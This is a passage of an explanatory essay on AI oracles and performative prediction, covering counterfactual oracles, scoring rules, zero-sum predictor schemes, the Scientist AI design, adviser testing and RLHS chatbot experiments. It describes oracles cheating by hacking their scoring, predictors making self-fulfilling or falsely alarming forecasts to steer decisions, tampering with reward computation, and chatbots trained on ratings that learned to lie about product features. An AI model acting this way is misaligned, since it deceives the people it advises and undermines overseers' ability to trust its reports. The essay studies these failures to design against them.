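Stuart Armstrong, who proposed several designs for oracles, compared them in a numerical example. An oracle announces a number *x* between −5 and 5, people react, and a number *y* follows. The loss is the squared difference between them. If *y* has the average *f*(*x*) and the standard deviation *g*(*x*), then

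expected loss = (*x* − *f*(*x*))² + *g*(*x*)².

For answers up to −1, *f*(*x*) is 2*x* + 2. Above that, the curve keeps rising for a while and then bends down. These four answers matter most:

| Answer | Average outcome | Standard deviation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| −2.5 | −3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Only the answers −2 and 4 are self-consistent, meaning that the average outcome after people hear the answer equals the answer. Their losses differ greatly because outcomes vary much more after an answer of 4. The answer −2.5 is off by half a unit, but it has a lower loss than either because the outcome that follows it is completely predictable.

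Armstrong also included a way to cheat. The answer 2.5 stands for a message that hacks the scoring system or tricks the people who run it, and its loss is zero. He then simulated four designs:

| Design | How it chooses an answer | Final answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deluded | Averages all past outcomes, ignoring its own influence | 4 in 69% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 or 9 |
| Low bandwidth | Tries the 11 whole numbers and keeps the best | −2 or −3, about equally often | 1 |
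| High bandwidth | Tries 101 numbers, in steps of 0.1, and keeps the best | 2.5 | 0, by cheating |
| Counterfactual | Averages only the outcomes that followed hidden answers | 1 | Only random variation, when the answer is hidden |

The deluded oracle never settles at −2, because small errors there grow. An answer of −1.9 leads to an average outcome of −1.8, so the next answer is further from −2. Retraining on outcomes the model has influenced leads here to either the worse of the two self-consistent answers or the lower limit of the scale. The low-bandwidth oracle avoids the cheat at 2.5 only because it is limited to whole numbers, and it would have found a cheat at 3.

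### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle removes the reward for influence by separating the answers that people use from the answers that train it:

1. Someone asks a question, and the oracle stores its answer where nobody can see it.
2. A random draw that the oracle can't foresee decides whether the answer stays hidden. In Armstrong's simulation, this happened one time in ten.
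3. If the answer stays hidden, people wait for the event. A simple program then compares the answer with the outcome and gives the reward.
4. If the draw releases the answer, people read it and act on it, but the oracle gets no reward for it.

If the probability of hiding an answer is *h*, then

expected reward = *h* × average score of the answer against the outcome when nobody reads it.

The answer can't affect that outcome, so a manipulative answer can't increase the oracle's reward. In step 4, it seems best to skip the training update, because a learning algorithm could treat a reward of zero as feedback on the answer.

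For medical warnings, a counterfactual oracle gives doctors the number they need, which is the patient's risk without treatment. At the hospital where retraining led to a score of 0.36, it would end up predicting the untreated risk of 0.50. The cases where its answers are hidden serve as a holdout group, except that the predictor is trained on their outcomes.

Armstrong later showed that the design doesn't need a reward. An ordinary sequence predictor can learn from a history in which a special marker appears wherever an answer was hidden. People then ask it to predict what will happen next, assuming the marker appears. The difference between this prediction and the one made without the marker estimates how much the answer itself would affect the event.

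Wei Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restates the idea in standard machine learning terms. The oracle learns from labelled examples, and its outputs cannot influence the labels. Training continues while people use the oracle, so it can adapt as the world changes. Episodes are selected at random for training.

Paul Christiano calls a closely related scheme "counterfactual oversight". The system does what it predicts a human would have told it to do, and humans give their actual verdict on a random subset of cases. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he emphasizes that people choose these cases only after the system has decided. If the system can't predict the choice, there can be no noticeable difference between the training cases and the rest, so good behavior on the training cases implies good behavior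 on the others. Christiano thinks this is more than most present-day applications need. He values it mainly as evidence that extreme cases can be handled by a very robust method that takes fairly few resources.

His guarantee covers what the system outputs, but not what happens afterwards. An answer that is harmless in storage can have large effects once people read it.

### Difficulties with hidden answers

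Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, are among those who recommend asking counterfactual questions, which an oracle answers by describing a world where nobody reads its answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that people ask a question because they intend to read the answer. In Armstrong's example, the counterfactual oracle answers 1, which is correct if nobody hears it, but the average outcome is 2 once people do.

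This matters for a travel-time forecast, which should account for how other drivers will react to it, but not for a doctor who needs to know a patient's risk without treatment. The design therefore suits warnings better than forecasts that people want to come true.

A second oracle can also undo the protection. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, one commenter imagines several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle for the same event, such as a movement in share prices. When one group hides its answer, the others are probably still publishing theirs. Suppose two banks use copies of the same model and each hides a tenth of its answers independently. In 90% of the cases where the first bank hides its answer and uses the outcome for training, traders have read the same answer from the second bank. A self-fulfilling answer then still earns a reward. The banks can prevent this by using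 one shared random draw to decide when both hide their answers, but competitors may not cooperate or even know about each other.

Every hidden answer also withholds help from someone, as in a holdout group. Hiding fewer answers leaves fewer people without help but slows learning. If an oracle answers a million questions and hides one answer in 1,000, it gets only 1,000 new training cases. Developers can reduce this trade-off by training the oracle on historical data first and using the hidden cases only to keep it up to date.

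The most contested difficulty is that a very capable model might work out from general knowledge that some answers make themselves true, even if training never rewarded one. Defenders of the design reply that training discourages such answers, because an answer that would come true only if people read it is wrong when they don't.

That reply assumes the model has learned the goal its developers intended. Alex Turner objects in the same discussion that a physical machine computes the score, and a capable system could tamper with it. A model that aims to match the outcome behaves the same as one that aims for a low recorded loss until tampering becomes possible, so developers can't use training records to tell which one they have. Wei Dai came to accept much of this. He concluded that developers would need a model that minimizes its error while ignoring any influence it has on the outcome,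 and called this a rather unnatural kind of agent.

A related worry is that a model might accept a worse score on one question to do better on later ones. A training method that scrambled a model's parameters after every failure and left them alone after every success would encourage this. Over a long time, the models that remain would be those whose behavior leads to success in future rounds, by whatever means. Gradient descent, the usual method, lacks this pressure because it adjusts a model to reduce its loss on the current case. Even so, it might produce models that look ahead if they are simpler or easier for training to find. The counterfactual oracle removes the reward for manipulation, which helps, but it does not guarantee what a model learns from the other rewards.

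### Why scoring rules stop rewarding honesty

Forecasters have long used scoring rules to reward honesty. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance gets the highest expected score by reporting 70%. Two proper rules are the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and the quadratic rule, which is based on squared error. Developers use the logarithmic rule to train language models. But *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most of the theory of scoring rules assumes the forecast doesn't affect the event, an assumption McCarthy stated in 1956.

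Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examined what happens without it. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster expects once the forecast is public. In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability *p* of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability is then

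*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be honest. Under the quadratic rule, none of them is the best:

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

An AI that minimized its expected error would forecast a 100% chance of a bank run, and that forecast would lead to a 95% chance of one. A forecast of 10% would have been accurate, because it would have led to a 10% chance of a run, and it would have been far better for depositors.

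A slightly exaggerated forecast scores better than an honest one because the inaccuracy adds very little error. Raising the forecast from 90% to 91% adds about 0.00001 to the expected error through inaccuracy, but it also makes a run slightly more likely, which removes about 0.005 of the expected error due to uncertainty.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast is dishonest, even when people react so mildly that only one honest forecast exists. If people's reactions vary smoothly and at random, an honest forecast almost never scores best. In a simulation of 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, and errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

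For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can make the error as small as desired if there is a known limit on how strongly people react. Such a rule is impractical because the penalty for the same mistake has to be enormously larger at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. If there are several honest answers, the rule always favors either the highest or the lowest. For questions with three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper rule can push the error below a certain size.

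*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and finds a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation. Another option is to hold the outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecast to match them, then repeat. This is the retraining that can lead to performative stability, and if it converges, the final forecast is honest. But which honest forecast it reaches depends on the starting point, so the newspaper could end up publishing either 10% or 90%.

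### Forecasts for each possible action

When doctors act only on forecasts above a threshold, there may be no forecast that matches the risk that results from it. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is exactly 70%, so the patient does not get extra care. Its error is 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any forecast above 70%.

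The unit could instead ask for two forecasts, one assuming the patient gets extra care and one assuming not. The doctors' response can then no longer make either forecast wrong. But only one of them can be checked against an outcome, which gives the predictor a new way to manipulate the decision. An honest forecast has an expected error of 0.16 if the patient gets extra care and 0.09 if not, because an outcome with a 90% chance of death is easier to predict than one with a 20% chance. The predictor therefore scores better if it falsely reports that extra care would be deadlier than withholding it. The unit then withholds the care, nobody tests the false forecast, and the 90% forecast is perfectly calibrated.

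Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this is a general problem. If a decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule for a single forecaster can guarantee that this action really is best, unless the rule favors particular outcomes.

Chen and colleagues found a remedy in 2011, which is to give every action some chance of being taken. They developed it for decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each possible action and someone then chooses among the actions. Suppose the unit takes the better-looking option 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time, and divides the score by the probability of the option it took. Then

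expected score = 0.95 × (score for the likely option ÷ 0.95) + 0.05 × (score for the unlikely option ÷ 0.05),

which is just the sum of the two scores. The probabilities cancel, so the predictor gains nothing by changing which option looks better. Honest forecasts have a total error of 0.25. Reporting a 95% risk with extra care raises it to 0.81. As *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains, forecasters don't need to know the exact probabilities as long as they trust that every action has some chance.

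If an intensive care unit randomly withheld extra care from 5% of such patients, 50 out of every 1,000 would go without it, causing about 35 additional deaths. The unit could lower the 5% to 0.1%, but it would then have to multiply the score for each untreated patient by 1,000. Hudson points out that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data, and that people often can't commit to taking an action at random if it is bad enough.

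Several papers try to avoid the requirement. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) asks for forecasts of something observable that stands in for an action's consequences, which lets the decision maker always choose the action that looks best. This approach depends on finding a good stand-in. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) offers a counterexample from microfinance, the lending of small sums. The decision maker could also let the expert choose the action and pay the expert in proportion to how good the result is, but that requires putting a value on every possible result, which is one of the hardest problems in making AI safe.

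### Setting two predictors against each other

Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors and scores each one by how much it beats the others. With two, the reward is

predictor 1's reward = predictor 2's error − predictor 1's error,

and predictor 2 gets the opposite amount. For each option, the decision maker believes the most favorable forecast that either predictor gives, and then takes the option that looks best. If predictor 2 is honest about the intensive care patient, predictor 1 can only lose by lying:

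| Predictor 1's report | What the unit does | Predictor 1's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 20% with extra care, 90% without | Gives extra care | 0 |
| Claims a 95% risk with extra care | Gives extra care | −0.56 |
| Claims a 10% risk without extra care | Withholds extra care | −0.64 |

Steering the unit toward a more predictable outcome no longer improves a predictor's score, because it reduces both predictors' errors by the same amount. The predictors also can't both gain from the same lie. If both claimed that extra care carries a 95% risk, the unit would withhold it and each would score zero. Either one could then raise its score to 0.56 by switching to the honest prediction of 20%, which would lead the unit to give extra care.

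Hudson proved that the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which neither predictor could gain by changing only its own report. Among scoring rules that don't favor particular outcomes, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve that, so honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. The method also works with many options, because the decision maker can compare half of them with the other half and repeat, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options.

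The proof assumes that the predictors have access to the same true probabilities. If one has better information than the other about a treatment, it could gain by steering the unit toward that treatment. Hudson leaves loosening this assumption to later work. The decision maker must also be willing to believe the more favorable forecast when the predictors disagree, which a cautious doctor might refuse to do. With exactly two predictors, averaging the forecasts also works if the decision maker's preferences meet a standard consistency condition.

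The AI is strictly rewarded for honesty only in its forecast for the action taken. The decision maker can extend this to other actions by sometimes choosing among them at random and, unlike in Chen and colleagues' method, can leave out any unacceptable action. The options also have to be specific. If "extra care" could mean anything from an additional check to a ventilator, an alarming forecast could still influence which one the patient gets.

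Hudson tested the method in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the user's decision. Without the zero-sum score, models became more accurate about whichever action the user took but much less accurate across all actions, and the user's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy rose and the user did better. Someone who checked only the forecasts for actions the user took would have preferred the manipulative models. In a second experiment, zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. Manipulation fell faster when the two predictions differed slightly than when the incentive to manipulate was removed.

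### Separating the prediction from the choice of what to publish

Another approach is to train a predictor without any reward that depends on the effects of its answers, and let a separate program choose what to publish. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design, called the Scientist AI. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the project, announced it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a way to get honest predictions from a system without goals of its own.

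The predictor learns from a fixed set of data. Developers may not reward it for what happens after they release its answers, and they may not even choose between versions of it on that basis. It can still answer questions about its own influence, such as how likely a bank run would be if the newspaper published a forecast of 10%. A separate program, the scaffold, uses these answers to look for a forecast *q* that satisfies

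*q* = predicted probability of the event if *q* is published.

In the bank example, 10%, 60% and 90% all qualify. The scaffold must choose among them using explicit criteria that people can audit. One permitted criterion is the lowest predicted harm. Using it, the scaffold would publish 10%, which is honest and also protects the bank.

When no forecast qualifies, Bengio and colleagues suggest using the one that comes closest. In the intensive care example, that would be 70%, under which patients get no extra care. The design's safety check might not prevent this, because it compares publishing an answer with publishing nothing, and without a forecast the patients might not get extra care either. Asking the predictor for the risk with and without extra care would avoid the problem, and its training doesn't reward a false answer about the option not taken.

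Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is small only if dangerous predictors are rare among predictors with similar errors and training doesn't favor them. They argue that both conditions hold but haven't shown this for specific dangers. They also allow later training runs to include outcomes that followed earlier answers. Those records would need to show which answers people had read, or the new predictor could repeat the mistake of naive updating.

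Heitzig's proposal concerns the scaffold's choice. Suppose a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Suppose too that 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if announced. An oracle that picks one is deciding the company's future, and a capable system could learn to exploit its freedom to choose. Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule.

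The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if people acted on all or any part of it, including the empty part, which represents no answer. Several sets may meet this condition, and the oracle reports the smallest. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest one exists. If the answer doesn't affect events, the set contains only one probability.

The result is easy to calculate if the oracle reports an interval, a higher forecast never makes success less likely, and people don't react more extremely to a range than to the numbers in it. The interval then runs from the probability with no answer to the honest forecast that people would reach by asking repeatedly. If the startup has a 40% chance of success without an answer, a forecast of 40% would discourage investors and lower the chance to about 31%. A forecast of 31% would lower it to about 23%, and so on down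 to 10%, so the oracle would report 10% to 40%. A wider version of the rule includes every honest forecast and would report 10% to 90%, so the designers still have to choose between the versions in advance.

Most warnings break one of these conditions, since a higher predicted risk leads to more treatment, which lowers the actual risk. Heitzig's general rule still applies. For the hospital that treats patients in proportion to their score, with a risk of 50% without treatment and 10% with it, the smallest interval is 30% to 50%. This range includes the stable score of 36%, and its upper end is the risk without treatment. A doctor would have to know what the upper end means, because the range alone doesn't show it.

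Heitzig suggests the rule to the Scientist AI's scaffold as a criterion that leaves nothing to discretion, but notes that the scaffold currently publishes a single answer, not a range. The rule also needs estimates of how people would react to answers they have never been given. Heitzig lists this as an open problem because only the published answer can be compared with an outcome. Even the simplest estimate, of what happens when there is no answer, is hard to check unless the oracle sometimes gives none.

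## Can an overseer identify the better adviser when rejected advice is never tried?

Developers can design the rewards that train an AI adviser, but an overseer, such as a hospital board or a regulator, often has only a record of what the adviser recommended, what the decision-maker did and what happened next. If a doctor rejects a recommendation, nobody learns how it would have turned out, so its defenders can always claim that it would have worked. If the doctor heeds a warning, nobody can show that the warning was false.

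*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies this situation mathematically, with a government and its opposition as the main example. In every round, a decision-maker and an adviser each pick one of several options. Only the decision-maker's choice takes effect, and an outside observer sees how well it turned out. After many rounds, the observer has to say which of the two is better informed.

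Here, one party is "more informed" than another only if it knows everything the other knows, plus something that would sometimes lead to a better choice. The theory doesn't cover cases where each party knows things the other doesn't, as is often true of a doctor and an AI system.

### Two explanations for one record

If both parties simply back the option they think best, the record may fit either answer. Suppose a minister considers 150 risky projects. Turning one down is worth 2 points, a success is worth 3 and a failure 1, so a project is worth approving if its chance of success is above one half. The figures below adapt an example from Babichenko:

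| Projects | Minister | Adviser | Successes on record | Potential successes if the adviser knows more | Potential successes if the minister knows more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Rejects | Says reject | None | 0 | 20 |
| 50 | Rejects | Says approve | None | 40 | 20 |
| 50 | Approves | Says approve | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Whether the adviser or the minister is the better judge depends on the 50 disputed projects in the middle row. Approving them would have gained 30 points if the adviser knows more, but lost 10 if the minister does. The minister rejected them all, so the record is the same in both cases. Knowing from another source that 80 of the 150 projects would succeed wouldn't help either, because both explanations imply that total.

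### A test that works when both choose at once

Babichenko then assumes that each party cares only about being named the more informed one. The observer uses a scoring test, which assigns a number to every combination of decision, recommendation and result, and averages these numbers over all rounds. The decision-maker wins if the average is above zero, and the adviser wins if it is below zero. The observer announces in advance who wins a tie.

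If both parties choose at the same time, a scoring test can always identify the more informed one in the long run, even if the options change from round to round. With two options, the score is the value of the result if both chose the same option, and minus that value if they chose differently. With *n* options, the observer divides the negative scores by *n* − 1. The decision-maker therefore tries to match the adviser, and the adviser tries not to be matched. A tie goes to the decision-maker.

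Suppose one of two options, chosen at random each time, is worth 3 and the other is worth 1. If only the adviser knows which is which, the decision-maker might as well toss a coin. The adviser then names the option worth 1. Half the time their choices match and the score is +1. Otherwise the decision-maker has picked the option worth 3 and the score is −3. The average is −1, so the adviser wins. If only the decision-maker knows, picking the better option a quarter of the time makes the average zero whatever the adviser does, and a tie counts as a win for the decision-maker.

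The adviser in this example wins by recommending the worse option, so the test identifies knowledge without rewarding good advice. It can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose both parties know that one option is worth 9 points and the other 1. The decision-maker's only safe strategy is to take the better option 10% of the time, because taking it more often would let the adviser win by recommending the worse one. The public then gets an average of 1.8 points per round, compared with 5 if the decision-maker tossed a coin.

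A better scoring test can't fix this. Babichenko proved that with two options, no scoring test can both identify the more informed party and guarantee the decision-maker more than half of what they could achieve if they were only trying to choose well. Half is a low standard because anyone can reach it by tossing a coin.

### When one party reacts to the other

In practice, a doctor usually reads an AI system's recommendation before deciding, and an opposition usually responds to what the government has done. Babichenko proved that no scoring test works for every problem in which the parties move in turn, whoever moves first. The party that moves second can always force a tie, even if it knows nothing, so a working test would have to award ties to the party that moves first. But in some situations the first party can force a tie while knowing less, and the test would then choose the wrong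 party. The problem is hard because comparing two uncertain options requires information about both, while each round reveals the result of only one.

The answer changes if one option is safe, meaning that everybody knows its result in advance. Many warnings roughly fit this description. Taking the precaution is the safe option, and carrying on as normal is the risky one. If the adviser speaks first, the observer can use the following test, shown here for a safe option worth 2 and a risky one worth 1 or 3:

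| Adviser recommends | Decision-maker takes | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Safe option | 2 | 0 |
| Safe option | Risky option | 3 | +1 |
| Safe option | Risky option | 1 | −1 |
| Risky option | Risky option | 3 | −1 |
| Risky option | Risky option | 1 | +1 |

A warning that the decision-maker heeds doesn't affect the score. A warning that the decision-maker ignores counts for or against the adviser, depending on what happens next. If the score is tied, the adviser wins. A decision-maker who knows more than the adviser can gain points by ignoring wrong warnings, but one who knows less can't expect to gain any, because the adviser can give the best advice every time.

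However, the strategy Babichenko uses to prove this would alarm a patient. The more informed decision-maker takes the risky option when the adviser is wrong to recommend it, to expose the mistake, and takes the safe option when the adviser is right to recommend the risky one, so that the adviser gets no credit.

If the decision-maker moves first, no scoring test works, even with a safe option. A decision-maker who always plays safe can never lose, because nobody sees what the risky option would have brought. Even an adviser who knows that playing safe was a mistake cannot prove it.

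Babichenko also describes ways to escape these results:

- When both parties choose at once, the observer can run the test only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and reward good results in all the others. Only 100 of the first 10,000 rounds are then tests, and the observer can make the chance of naming the wrong party as small as desired.
- The parties can take turns as decision-maker, which gives each of them a track record.
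- Both can forecast the result of the action that the decision-maker takes, and the observer can compare their errors with a proper scoring rule.

Forecasts are the easiest of these to request from an AI system. But if doctors treat every flagged patient, the observer can check only forecasts about treated patients. An adviser could make those forecasts well and still be poor at identifying who needed treatment.

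### Why it pays to warn about everything

An adviser that wants a good record has a simpler strategy than any of these. Suppose the overseer penalizes each recorded miss by an amount *M*, and the adviser believes that an event has probability *p* if nobody acts. If people act on every warning and the intervention works, then

expected penalty for silence = *p* × *M*,

expected penalty for a warning = 0.

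Warning is better whenever *p* is above zero, however small it is. An adviser that warns about every case therefore has a perfect record.

The overseer can remove this incentive by charging a fee *f* for every warning. The adviser then warns only if *p* is greater than *f*/*M*. Nobody has to know which warnings were false, because the fee is the same for true and false ones. Adviser B, which issued twice as many warnings as adviser A to catch the same 100 dangerous cases, would pay twice as much.

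To find the right fee, let *H* be the harm the event does, *C* the full cost of intervening, and *e* the share of threatened events that the intervention prevents. Intervening is worthwhile if

*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*.

The adviser will warn in exactly these cases if the fee is *C* and the penalty for a miss is *e* × *H*, the harm that a warning would have avoided. For example, if the event costs $100,000 and a $4,000 intervention prevents 80% of such events, intervening is worthwhile when the risk is above 5%. A fee of $4,000 and a penalty of $80,000 give the adviser the same threshold.

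*C* has to include the price of the treatment, side effects, delays, staff time, and the attention that each warning takes away from the others. If the overseer leaves any of these out, the adviser still warns too often. If the fee is too high, the adviser keeps quiet about real dangers. The overseer also needs to know *e*, which it can't learn from the record of heeded warnings.

The incentive reverses when a warning leads to a definitive test. The test exposes false alarms while missed problems stay hidden, so the adviser protects its record by staying silent.

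### Banks and flood alerts

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) analyzes over-warning in the reports that banks file about possible money laundering. The US government fined banks for failing to report transfers that later proved criminal, but not for reporting innocent ones. In the model, a bank sees an imperfect signal about each transfer and can choose whether to report the transfer, but can't convey how suspicious it is.

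Suppose 1% of transfers are laundering and the bank's signal about each transfer is right 90% of the time. If the bank reports only transfers with a bad signal, about 8% of its reports are correct. If it reports every transfer, 1% of its reports are correct, which is the rate the government already knew. A transfer with a good signal still has about a 0.1% chance of being laundering. If investigators have a one-in-ten chance of discovering a missed case and the fine is $10 million, the bank will report even these transfers as long as filing a report costs less than about $1,100.

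Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report. The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates more. That already makes a bank more likely to be caught for failing to report, and a higher fine would push it into reporting everything. Takáts found US figures consistent with the model, since fines and reports had risen while prosecutions had fallen.

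Tougher oversight doesn't always have this effect. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, but the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

People can over-warn even when everyone sees the false alarms, if only misses are punished. In 2006 Italy's civil protection service failed to predict a storm that killed people in the province of Vibo Valentia, and prosecutors put officials on trial. Altamura, Ferraris and colleagues (2011), in *The legal status of Uncertainty*, counted the alerts that followed:

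| Year | Alerts | Heavy-rain events | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 54 | 34 | 37% |
| 2007 | 49 | 9 | 82% |
| 2008 | 80 | 24 | 70% |
| 2009 | 131 | 46 | 65% |

Altamura and colleagues blame fear of prosecution, but caution that four years is a short series. The figures only partly support their explanation. The service issued far more alerts in 2009 than in 2006, but there was also more heavy rain, and the share of false alerts fell after 2007. That share also appears to be accurate only if the service predicted every event, because it was calculated by subtracting the number of events from the number of alerts, then dividing by the number of alerts.

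### Ratings given before the consequences

An overseer who can't score advice by its results may ask people to rate it instead. Developers train many chatbots this way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If people judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, they reward what sounds right.

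*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage with chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see which of three products have it. The researchers scored the shopper's benefit as −1 for buying a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the score is the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scores 1.

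A larger language model played the shopper and supplied the ratings for training. In one condition it rated the chatbot straight after the conversation. In the other, called hindsight simulation, it first learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement. These are the results for one small model, Llama 2:

| When the simulated shopper rated the chatbot during training | Final satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Benefit to shopper (−1 to 1) |
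|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71% of shoppers bought something unsuitable, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another small model, Llama 3, on 200 people:

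| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

An overseer who looked only at the first row would have slightly preferred the chatbot that misled people.

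### Does simulated hindsight solve the problem?

Real hindsight, like any other record of advice, doesn't show what would have happened with the options people didn't try. In the human study, buyers learned only about the product they had bought, and people who bought nothing learned nothing new. Training on such partial information can leave some deception in place. In one example, a shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The shopper bought the $950 model, found that it had adjustable racks and had no reason to complain.

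A simulator can show the rater what every option would have led to. Liang and colleagues also tried this, and it aligned ratings with benefits. They argue that the simulator needn't be very accurate. Although the chatbot can change what a rater expects, it can't change the simulated outcome if the simulator never sees the conversation, so the simulator's errors don't reward the chatbot for lying about results. In the last row of the first table, a weaker simulator reduced the benefit only from 0.18 to 0.12, which supports their argument.

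That removes one incentive, but a chatbot can still earn good ratings by steering people toward options that the simulator overrates. This hardly matters in the shop, where a product's suitability can be checked against a list of features. To judge a medical warning, the simulator would have to predict what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment, which the overseer doesn't know. A simulator trained on ordinary hospital records might treat asthma as protective, as the pneumonia model did. If it instead exaggerated the danger of leaving patients untreated, raters would reward excessive warnings.

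Simulated hindsight protects raters from persuasive advice, but it relies on the simulator to predict outcomes that nobody observed. It can still be an improvement, because an overseer can test a simulator against trials and holdout groups before using it in training, whereas a rater's expectations change with each conversation.

### When alarms are followed by nothing

The people who receive warnings judge the adviser too, when they decide whether to keep responding. They can't easily tell a false alarm from a successfully treated emergency either. If they lose trust when no harm follows an alarm, they could stop responding to an effective adviser because acting on its advice prevented the harm.

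The best evidence on such alarms is mixed and comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared areas with different rates of false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people soon after severe weather and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. But people didn't seem to know how common false alarms were. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. The weather service doesn't tell the public when a warning was false, so people have to judge from experience.

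Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern states. A county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether people took protective action, and people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. The false alarm rate in respondents' counties averaged almost 90%, so the results may not apply to places where warnings are usually right.

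Findings from experiments with machine alarms also conflict. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites research in which frequent false alarms made operators respond more slowly and less often. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes some driving simulations with similar results and others in which drivers complied about equally whatever the false alarm rate.

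In all these cases the false alarms were false, because taking shelter doesn't stop a tornado. The studies therefore can't show how people react when their own action prevents the danger. Someone who knows that treatment usually works might not hold it against the adviser when the predicted harm doesn't occur.

How people understand an alarm probably matters too. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* argues that compliance falls most when people take alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk. It notes that people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière justified, although the feared eruption never came.

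A low-effort first response can also make false alarms easier to accept. In *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, people who expected a clinician to check each alert with them tended not to see false alarms as a serious problem, because they could say they were fine. This check also gives the overseer some evidence about the warning before any treatment has changed the outcome.

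## What can be tested when every warning must be answered?

Some warnings are too serious to leave unanswered, even at random. No hospital would ignore one in ten alerts about imminent cardiac arrest, and no airline would keep flying an engine that its monitoring system expects to fail. Other warnings are too rare. If the operator of a dam receives one warning of structural failure in ten years, random withholding would produce no useful comparison. An overseer can still test such advisers, but every method puts something else in place of the missing outcome:

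| Method | What it reveals | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | What happens in live cases when nobody sees the predictions | Patients, data and usual care stay the same after launch |
| Closed cases | Whether the adviser reaches the answer on record | The answer is right, and earlier decisions didn't shape it |
| Expert review | Whether the warning was reasonable at the time | Experts can recognize danger without seeing the untreated outcome |
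| Surviving evidence | The state of the patient or machine when the warning came | That state would have led to the predicted harm |
| Rerunning the task | Results from the same starting point with different advice | Someone can restore the starting point |
| Related forecasts | Accuracy on questions that the advice can't affect | Skill on those questions carries over to the warnings |

### Predictions that nobody sees

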